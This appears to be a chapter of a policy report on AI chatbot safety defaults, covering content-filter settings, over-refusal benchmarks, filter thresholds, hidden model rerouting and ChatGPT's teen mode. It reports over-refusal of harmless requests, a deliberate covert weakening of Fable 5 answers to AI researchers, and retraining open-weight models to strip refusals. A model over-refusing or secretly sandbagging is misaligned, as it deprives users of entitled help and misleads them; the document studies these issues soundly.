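An active choice would reduce both problems. A provider could ask every new operator who the app is for before supplying any answers, and set the filters accordingly. Operators' needs differ widely, one of the conditions that favour an active choice in Carroll and colleagues' model, and operators have to go through some set-up anyway. Neither Google's nor Microsoft's instructions include a compulsory question like this.

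### When loosening a setting needs approval

Azure's approval rule resembles the British mobile networks' age check, since anyone can tighten the filter but removing it takes permission. The networks checked only whether the customer was an adult, while Microsoft considers what the customer wants to do. Microsoft could therefore, in principle, let a company that studies hate speech turn off the hate filter and refuse an anonymous customer with no clear purpose.

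Requiring the provider's approval to loosen a setting is most useful when the setting protects third parties but some people, such as security researchers, have a good reason to loosen it. The provider can then loosen it for them without doing so for everyone.

But Microsoft allows only managed customers to apply. A small charity that moderates a suicide support forum might have an excellent reason to turn off the self-harm filter, yet it can't apply without that status. It can raise the threshold to high, but that setting still blocks discussions of suicide methods, which its moderators may need the model to read.

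The approval rule also doesn't consistently match the seriousness of the risk. In the older guide, Microsoft lets any customer turn off its jailbreak detector, which is on by default and looks for deliberate attempts to make the model break its rules, including those on dangerous subjects. But customers need approval to turn off the violence filter, even for an app used only by adult novelists.

### What customers and models do in practice

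None of these documents gives the share of operators that have changed a setting. Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default, but it is unclear whether most apps run without them or most large operators turn them on. Google is well placed to know, because operators send their settings with their requests. Britain also lacked take-up figures for its internet filters until Ofcom collected them from the broadband companies.

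The documents are also an imperfect guide to how the models behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can't cover every situation, and it sometimes teaches a model the wrong thing. A model may also learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason and then behave badly in a new situation.

OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that measure how well its models follow the document. The company reports that newer models do better, but acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models against rules written after their release. Testing is the only way to find out whether the novelist would get the scene and how often each system would wrongly refuse it.

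### Models that anyone can run

All the limits described so far depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it said were for teams that wanted to "run and customize models on their own infrastructure". The smaller one can run on a well-equipped home computer.

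Whoever runs either model decides which protections it has. That person can choose whether to install a separate filter, and OpenAI has no user account to restrict. OpenAI trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train a model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. When OpenAI released the models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could do this and that it would be unable to withdraw access.

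Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes some skill, but only one person has to do it, because they can post the altered copy online for everyone else to download. A root-level rule that nobody can override in ChatGPT is therefore only a default in an open-weight model.

Modified open-weight models mostly benefit the novelist. If every hosted service refused to write the stabbing, the novelist could use one of these models instead, and the main person affected would be an adult who had chosen it. These models also put some pressure on strict providers, as OpenAI expects competition to do to operators that restrict their users too much. A pupil whose school chose the app does not benefit from this competition.

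Open-weight models are a bigger problem for limits that protect other people. Refusing to help with a weapon does little good if the same person can get equally good help from a model on their own computer. The refusal still stops people who lack the equipment or determination to switch. A fixed limit on a hosted service is most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

Companies that host open-weight models can still add protections. The Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral models on Azure can run behind the same medium-severity filter as OpenAI's models. An operator can avoid Microsoft's approval process by downloading the weights of one of these models and running it elsewhere, and its app's users would probably never know it had done so.

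## What AI safety filters refuse by mistake

Researchers and AI companies have published very different figures for how often AI systems refuse harmless requests.

### How testers measure wrong refusals

A fair test needs one group of prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer and another group that deserve a refusal. Neither score means much alone, because a model can get a perfect score on the first group by answering everything or on the second by refusing everything.

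*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test for mistaken refusals by language models, with prompts such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *OR-Bench* (2024) automated prompt writing so that testers could use far more prompts. *XSTest* found that several leading models refused safe requests because they gave too much weight to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". British web filters may have made the same kind of mistake when they blocked drain-cleaning firms that advertised "unblocking".

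*OR-Bench* counts a refusal as a mistake whenever "a safe and plausible answer is possible", even if the refusal follows the company's own rules. For example, if a company forbids its model to discuss theft, the test still counts it as a mistake when the model refuses to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Choosing the prompts that deserve a refusal is also difficult. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 prompts about biological research and has a separate control set of 15 prompts that models should refuse. Each control prompt has to involve high-risk material, aim explicitly at harm, ask for usable instructions, have no defensive or medical purpose, and be specific enough for reviewers to agree that a model should refuse it. *RefusalBench* ran each control prompt five times on each of 19 models. The control set can distinguish a model that refuses few research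 prompts because it judges them well from one that hardly refuses anything. But because the set has only 15 prompts, each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points of a model's refusal rate on it.

Experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A difference of one or two points between models' scores on mental health replies may therefore reflect who rated them.

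### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

Older tests for mistaken refusals have become too easy for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran public test prompts on models from 2025 and 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of prompts in XSTest, an older test. They refused 15 to 45 per cent in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder, and 60 to 98 per cent in sets of harmful prompts. These figures count only unanimous refusals that the model itself wrote.

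The same study distinguished refusals written by the model from blocks by a separate filter. It sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026. The filter stopped 794 before they reached the model, and the model refused another 790. The filter blocked 517 of the 5,914 prompts that the tests' makers had labelled harmless, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 146 such blocks, two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and two smaller models had none.

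On the hard version of OR-Bench, Opus 5's filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals, and retraining the model to refuse less would not have prevented those.

Anthropic's own tests produced much more favorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on safety testing published with the model, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 subject areas. The company tested each model both without instructions, as an operator would first receive it, and in Anthropic's chat app, where the model has standing instructions for handling risky subjects.

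| Model | Helped with harmful requests, no instructions | Helped with harmful requests, chat app | Refused harmless requests, no instructions | Refused harmless requests, chat app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.9% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

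The chat app's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The trade-off looks worthwhile for Fable 5.1, because the instructions prevented about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 3 wrong refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. A better model can reduce both errors together. Fable 5 had lower rates of both than Sonnet 5, with and without the instructions.

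People would also disagree about some of the 5.3 per cent. Anthropic graded strictly, and marked Fable 5.1 down when it refused to name a drug dose but then explained how to inject more safely. A drugs charity might consider that a good answer.

Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of harmless requests in Anthropic's test and 23.6 per cent on the hard version of OR-Bench. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic ran its test with the separate filters off, but the model's own refusals were still about 70 times as frequent on OR-Bench. The rest of the gap probably comes from the prompts, because people who build hard tests look for harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The 23.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets a refusal.

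### What the separate filters add

Anthropic's early separate filters, which it calls classifiers, were built mainly to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The next version refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wrong refusals therefore fell from about 3,800 to about 500 per million harmless requests.

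The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from those numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper about the second version, describes the 0.38 per cent as the refusal rate itself, not an increase. When Anthropic introduced the first version, it reported that the increase was not statistically significant, so some or all of it may have been due to chance.

The second version makes fewer mistakes partly because it checks suspicious requests twice. The first check uses little computing power and screens every request. It can be overcautious because it only passes the requests it flags to a more accurate second check. If the first check wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 1 per cent of those, the system wrongly refuses only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

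Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters. It was the most capable model the company had made generally available at the time. The filters covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, and reported that they took effect in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

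This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05 per cent, because it includes correct blocks and because a session can contain many requests. If each session had ten requests and the filters acted on one request in 200 at random, they would affect about 5 per cent of sessions.

The rate also depends heavily on what people ask. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the filters act on about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could therefore face a much higher rate than the average of under 5 per cent.

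Error rates have not fallen steadily since then. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August it loosened the biology filter, which cut the biology requests affected by about 85 per cent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch but still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

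### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

A filter's threshold sets the balance between refusing allowed requests and letting forbidden ones through. In an invented example, a filter scores 1,000 requests that the rules allow and 100 that they forbid. Most allowed requests get low scores and most forbidden ones get high scores, but the groups overlap. A nurse's question about a fatal dose may score 70, and a carefully worded request from a poisoner may score 30.

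| Score | Allowed requests | Forbidden requests | Wrong refusals if blocking starts here | Forbidden requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 700 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20–39 | 200 | 8 | 300 | 2 |
| 40–59 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 60–79 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80–100 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 60 |

With a blocking threshold of 80, the filter wrongly refuses only 5 people but misses 60 forbidden requests. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches 30 more forbidden requests and adds 25 wrong refusals. Lowering it from 60 to 40 catches another 20 but adds 70 wrong refusals, or 3.5 for each additional forbidden request caught. Lowering it from 40 to 20 adds 25 wrong refusals for each additional forbidden request caught.

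The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If the forbidden requests are for crude jokes, a company might stop at 80. If they could lead to a biological weapon, even 25 wrong refusals for each extra catch may be worth it. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It chose to accept wrong refusals, describing a "safety margin" of blocked requests that were very likely harmless.

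A better filter reduces the overlap. If retraining moved half of the allowed requests that score 40 or more down to a score of 10, a threshold of 40 would wrongly refuse 50 allowed requests and still miss only 10 forbidden ones. The August update to the biology filter was partly this kind of change. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. The company also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends), but it gave no figure for how many such requests the filter missed, and the 85 per cent figure doesn't cover them.

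Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse just after replying. At one threshold, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 1 per cent of the others. That 1 per cent is 20 times the rate of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, and would be high for a filter that blocks answers. It is easier to accept here because the method only flags conversations for monitoring, so the user still gets an answer when a flag is mistaken.

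In the example, about one request in 11 is forbidden. The share is far smaller in real systems. OpenAI pointed out that a detector for rare cases may flag more safe conversations than unsafe ones, just as web filters could block more harmless sites than unsuitable ones.

### Whose requests the filters refuse

Fable 5's first biology filter interrupted people with health questions, among others. Anthropic said the August update would interrupt far fewer questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and would give healthcare workers more help with clinical questions. Professional biologists gained less, because the filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecule design. Those blocks follow Anthropic's rules, but they also block requests from people developing medicines.

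The models themselves do not appear to refuse harmless questions about suicide more often than harmless questions in general. In the chat app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45 per cent of harmless requests on suicide and self-harm, against 0.34 per cent across all subjects, a difference well within the margin of error.

Security researchers have a harder time because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Fable 5.1's filters allow people to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that companies usually distribute, because attackers often have only those. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs. In one test, Fable 5.1's filters also wrongly blocked some purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, though less often than Fable 5's did. A language model decided which sessions were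 purely defensive, so the result partly depends on its judgement.

OpenAI similarly warned that its filters might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. Both companies offer looser access to people who can show a legitimate purpose. This helps a security firm or a drug company but does little for a patient who wants to understand a blood test, since the patient has no professional status to verify and may need the answer that evening.

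Anthropic's overall results combine Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so they could hide a problem that affects speakers of one language. If each language had the same number of prompts and all of Fable 5.1's wrong refusals in the chat app were in Hindi, the rate for Hindi speakers would be about 2.4 per cent, seven times the published average. Speakers of a dialect missing from the test could face an even higher rate without changing the average. The results also combine all 16 subjects, so they could hide frequent refusals on one of them. British web filters often blocked sites about sexual health and identity, so separate results for questions on those subjects would be useful.

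### What the user sees

A filter can stop a request without openly refusing it. The user may instead get an answer from another model, or a deliberately weaker answer from the same one.

| Case | Who answers | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through the API, with no fallback set up | Nobody | Whatever the operator chooses to display |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, on biology or cybersecurity | A less capable Claude model | A notice and a label name the new model |
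| Fable 5 at launch, on building advanced AI | Fable 5, with its answer weakened | Nothing |
| ChatGPT in September 2025, on sensitive subjects | A model OpenAI considers safer | The model's name, but only if the user asks |

ChatGPT's rerouting began with conversations about distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some of these to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models.

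By October, OpenAI was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead. This was not necessarily worse for the user, since clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations than GPT-4o, an older model. But someone who was merely sad, or writing a sad story, could be switched from the model they had picked without knowing why the tone had changed. OpenAI's September and October announcements gave no figure for how often this happened.

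From the start, Anthropic has told users when its biology and cybersecurity filters switch a conversation to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Switching is on by default. If a user turns it off, the filter stays on, but a flagged message pauses the conversation and the user can edit the message.

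Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI differently. When Fable 5 detected one, it gave a deliberately less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers objected so strongly that the company reversed the policy within about a day.

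In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it hid this safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more wrong refusals as it refined the visible version. Secrecy may therefore have reduced the number of mistakes, but it made each one worse. An engineer who could have gone elsewhere after an open refusal may instead get quietly weakened code and spend days looking for the fault in their own work.

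### Contesting a block

Users who see Anthropic's notice can edit the message, try again or report a mistake through a "Send feedback" button, and some can apply for less restricted access. The company says these reports help it improve the filters, but its help page doesn't say that users will get a reply or can appeal. British mobile customers, by contrast, could take a dispute about a blocked website to the British Board of Film Classification.

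Users who know a request was blocked may still not know why, because the filters check everything Claude reads, including files, search results and stored notes about the user. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger them. Some users are also charged for requests refused by mistake. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its filters stop before Claude writes anything, including those stopped by the biology filter. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and only in the categories where wrong refusals are rarest.

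People can't question a hidden intervention unless they suspect it happened. ChatGPT users could ask which model was active, but only those who already suspected a switch would think to ask. OpenAI later planned to tell users of its coding tool Codex about rerouting and link them to a page where they could apply for access, according to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum.

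When Fable 5 secretly weakened an answer, nobody could have contested it, because it looked like any other poor answer. Critics learned of the policy from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, and they might never have known about it if Anthropic had left that paragraph out.

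## Age prediction, parental controls and adult access in chatbots

A restricted account mode depends on a judgement about the user, usually whether they are under 18. A mistaken judgement affects every conversation on the account, whereas a filter that wrongly blocks a question about a blood test affects only one answer. ChatGPT's teen mode is the best-documented example of such a mode. OpenAI started with controls that families had to set up, and within a year it had a mode that teenagers are supposed to get automatically.

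### From an opt-in to an automatic teen mode

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), either a parent or a teenager could invite the other to link accounts. Linking automatically reduced the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent could turn these protections off.

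The protections were on by default for linked accounts, but linking was opt-in and required two people to act. These protections therefore didn't cover teenagers whose parents had never heard of the controls, or teenagers who ignored the invitation.

Age prediction removed the need for a parent to act. OpenAI began using it on consumer accounts on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT applies the protections even if they gave an adult's date of birth. When the system is unsure or has too little information, OpenAI's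 policy is to choose the safer experience.

OpenAI announced the third step on 18 August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It now places anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in ChatGPT for Teens. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the worldwide rollout should take two weeks. The new mode adds homework reminders and a schedule for "study mode", in which ChatGPT guides a pupil through a problem instead of giving the answer. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should avoid sexual roleplay with teenagers, and it should also not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

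### What a parent can change and a teenager cannot

Parents who link accounts today get more settings than in 2025. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the default for each. The main settings are listed below.

| Setting | Starting position |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On |
| Safety notifications to the parent | On |
| Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On |
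| Saved memories | On, except in some regions |
| Voice and image generation | On |
| Browsing public websites through ChatGPT's work tools | On |
| Study mode and scheduled study hours | Off |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off |

The settings that are on by default include both protections and features that a parent might want to restrict. A family that links accounts and changes nothing gets the content safeguard and the notifications, but no limit on hours. It also lets OpenAI train its models on the teenager's conversations. The research on defaults suggests that many families will leave these settings unchanged, including the training setting, which mainly benefits OpenAI.

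According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, a parent may be able to turn off "Reduce sensitive content", but this removes only that safeguard. Other teen protections and age restrictions may still apply. ChatGPT for Teens therefore combines settings a parent controls with limits that nobody in the family can change.

A teenager whose ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's can't change the settings the parent manages, but can end the link at any time. ChatGPT then notifies the parent, which in practice is all that discourages the teenager from ending it. The parent can no longer manage the account or receive safety notifications, but the content safeguard should stay on, because the teen mode now applies it with or without a linked parent.

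Teenagers may also have an easier way around the content safeguard. They can invite a parent themselves, and OpenAI's instructions don't mention any check that the person who accepts is a parent. A 16-year-old might be able to link to a 19-year-old friend and ask the friend to turn the safeguard off.

The link between a parent's and a teenager's accounts ends when ChatGPT classifies the teenager as 18 or older. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the account holder and any linked parent get about a week's notice. If the classification is wrong, the parent can't correct it. Only the teenager can verify their age, and a 16-year-old about to gain an adult account has little reason to do so.

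### How a misclassified adult gets out

Adults the system mistakes for teenagers can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections or prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been put in the teen mode and felt that the process for getting out invaded their privacy.

An adult can leave the restricted settings by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. The document must show the user's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the document number. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops running age prediction on the account.

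Verification therefore replaces one use of personal data with another. Users who verify their age show their face or passport to a company they may never have heard of. Otherwise, OpenAI continues to estimate their age from their habits and the subjects they discuss. British mobile networks similarly asked customers for identity documents before removing a filter, but they had not first analysed those customers' conversations.

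Leaving the teen mode has also become less certain. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. It now says that age verification isn't available to every account, and that a fault on phones shows the option to some people who can't use it. Adults can still verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teen mode, but others have to check whether their account is eligible.

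### What outside testers found

The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises parents about media. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, repeating its July and early August tests after the August launch, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

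Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, which might be what parents worry about most. But after the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that warranted it.

The testers also registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer experience when in doubt, because a user's claim to be 13 on a new account is a strong reason to doubt the adult date of birth. The system may need weeks of activity before it changes its estimate, in which case it would miss a child who opens a new account to avoid the restrictions.

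Parental notifications failed in a similar way. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI warns that notifications may take a few hours to start after linking and that trained reviewers assess these concerns first, so delay could explain some of the missing alerts. Even so, the lack of alerts would badly mislead a parent who had just linked accounts because of a crisis.

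The study features were easy to avoid. A teenager could delete the "@study" prefix from the message box to leave study hours set by a parent, or choose "Show me the answer".

Common Sense Media has no obvious reason to oppose OpenAI. One of its directors called the 2025 controls "a good starting point", and the institute takes money from AI companies whose products it assesses. Its comparison of July with late August can't separate the effects of the new teen mode from those of any other change OpenAI made in those weeks, but the failures matter regardless of their cause.

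### The adult mode that never launched

OpenAI wanted to identify teenagers partly so that it could relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. It had been considering this since at least May 2024, when it said it was exploring whether it could allow erotica and other adult material "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024).

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults", as quoted by Futurism. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025), and compared the plan to age ratings for films.

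OpenAI postponed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March to work on other things. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 25 March that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this the next day, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in September 2026.

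Age errors were only one of the reasons. OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight outside experts, unanimously opposed the plan in January. They thought minors would find a way in and feared that adults would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some investors thought the plan would make too little money to justify the risk to the company's reputation.

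Perfect age checks would have answered the objection about minors but not the objection about dependence, which concerns adults who choose the feature for themselves. Mill and Feinberg would have left that choice to competent adults, and Altman had said that ChatGPT would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

### Where the 12 per cent comes from

News reports about OpenAI's adult mode often mention that the company's age-prediction system took 12 per cent of minors for adults, a figure The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the system was making this error "at one point", a qualification that later reports tend to omit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* likewise says "at times". The figure is an internal one from some earlier period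 and doesn't measure the system in use now. OpenAI didn't give the Journal a better figure, but said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

The Journal also put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. Twelve per cent of that is 12 million, and both Engadget and The Decoder wrote that millions of minors could have reached erotic chats. The 12 million figure is an upper estimate. Teenagers who give their real age go into the teen mode without any prediction, so the number is smaller if the 12 per cent applies only to those who claim to be adults. Many of the 12 million would also have had no interest in the feature. If OpenAI had kept to "verified adults" and required a selfie or a passport, a wrong prediction alone would not have let anyone in, but The Next Web describes the plan as relying on prediction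 instead of firm identity checks.

The Next Web, citing the Financial Times report, gives another figure, an error rate of about 10 per cent of users. This may be a looser version of the same number. If both figures are right, almost 10 per cent of adults would be wrongly placed in the teen mode, and they would make up half the people in it. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so roughly one in ten is a teenager. Among a million users, the system would misclassify 12 per cent of the 100,000 teenagers, or 12,000. An overall error rate of 10 per cent means 100,000 mistakes, so the other 88,000 would be adults, equal to the number of teenagers correctly placed in the teen mode.

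### How the cut-off divides the errors

OpenAI has not published how often it mistakes adults for teenagers. As with content filters, reducing this error tends to increase the opposite one, mistaking teenagers for adults. Suppose the system gives each user a percentage chance of being under 18 and puts them in the teen mode if the chance is above a cut-off. The table uses invented numbers for a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and assumes the percentages are accurate.

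| Cut-off | Minors treated as adults | Adults in the teen mode | Share of teen-mode users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 14% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 20,000 | 21% |
| 30% | 12,000 | 40,000 | 31% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 76,000 | 44% |

A 30 per cent cut-off misclassifies 12 per cent of minors as adults, which matches the reported error rate. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 30 per cent protects 13,000 more minors and restricts 20,000 more adults, or about 1.5 adults for each minor. Lowering it further to 10 per cent protects another 8,000 minors and restricts another 36,000 adults, or 4.5 adults for each minor. The last few minors are harder to identify without restricting many adults because they use ChatGPT much as adults do.

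To find the best cut-off, let *M* be the harm of treating a minor as an adult and *A* the harm of treating an adult as a minor. For someone with a chance *p* of being under 18, the teen mode does less harm on average if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*. The two sides are equal when

*p* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*).

The cut-off for restricting a user should be a 50 per cent probability that they are a minor if exposing a minor is as bad as restricting an adult, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. "When in doubt, choose the safer experience" therefore means very little until OpenAI states its cut-off.

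The harm from a wrong age prediction depends on what the teen and adult modes allow. Today, a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as an adult gets the ordinary version, which still restricts erotica. If an adult mode had relied on age prediction, the same error would have given that teenager access to erotica. To reduce that risk, a careful company would have lowered the cut-off for placing users in the teen mode. More adults who write like teenagers would then have been restricted by a feature meant to give adults more freedom.

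*A* is lower when adults can easily leave the teen mode. If an adult can do so in two minutes with a selfie, OpenAI can reasonably set a low cut-off. *A* is much larger if verification is unavailable or the adult won't submit a photograph. A parent's confirmation of a child's age could reduce both errors, but OpenAI doesn't accept it.

### What other chatbots do

Two other large providers have adopted simpler and stricter rules. Families of teenagers who died or were harmed had sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November. It offered them other features, such as interactive stories, and said it would introduce age checks. Neither teenagers nor their parents could lift this limit.

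Meta initially planned to let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters or block particular characters, through controls it announced in October 2025. Its general assistant would stay available, with protections for teenagers. In January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to all AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered people who gave a teenager's birthday and people Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction.

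OpenAI lets parents loosen one safeguard, but Character.AI did not let them loosen any. Character.AI's stricter rule avoids a complicated settings page, but it makes age errors worse for adults. An adult mistaken for a minor loses the product's main function on Character.AI, while an adult placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can still use most of ChatGPT.

### Laws and lawsuits

Lawmakers have started to write some of these defaults into law. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to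 engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

These duties depend on the company knowing the user's age. A company that never checks may know of very few minors, so the law alone gives it a weak reason to start. Australia puts more pressure on companies to check. Since 9 March 2026, codes under its Online Safety Act have required companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children, and to check users' ages where the risk is high.

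US senators from both parties have proposed going further. Their GUARD Act would ban minors from companion chatbots, require age verification and make it a crime to knowingly provide children with a chatbot that can produce sexual content. Parents could not make an exception, even if they thought a companion chatbot was good for their lonely 17-year-old. Every adult who wanted to use a companion chatbot would also have to prove their age, including adults whom age-prediction systems had never mistaken for minors.

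State governments are also using existing law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege, but have not yet proved, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

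Families have also sued OpenAI, which by March 2026 faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, according to The Next Web. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times.

The states' argument about how OpenAI described its product bears on defaults. A company that advertises alerts to parents encourages them to rely on those alerts. If the alerts fail, as they did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the advertisement may become part of the case against the company.

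### Parents, teenagers and adults

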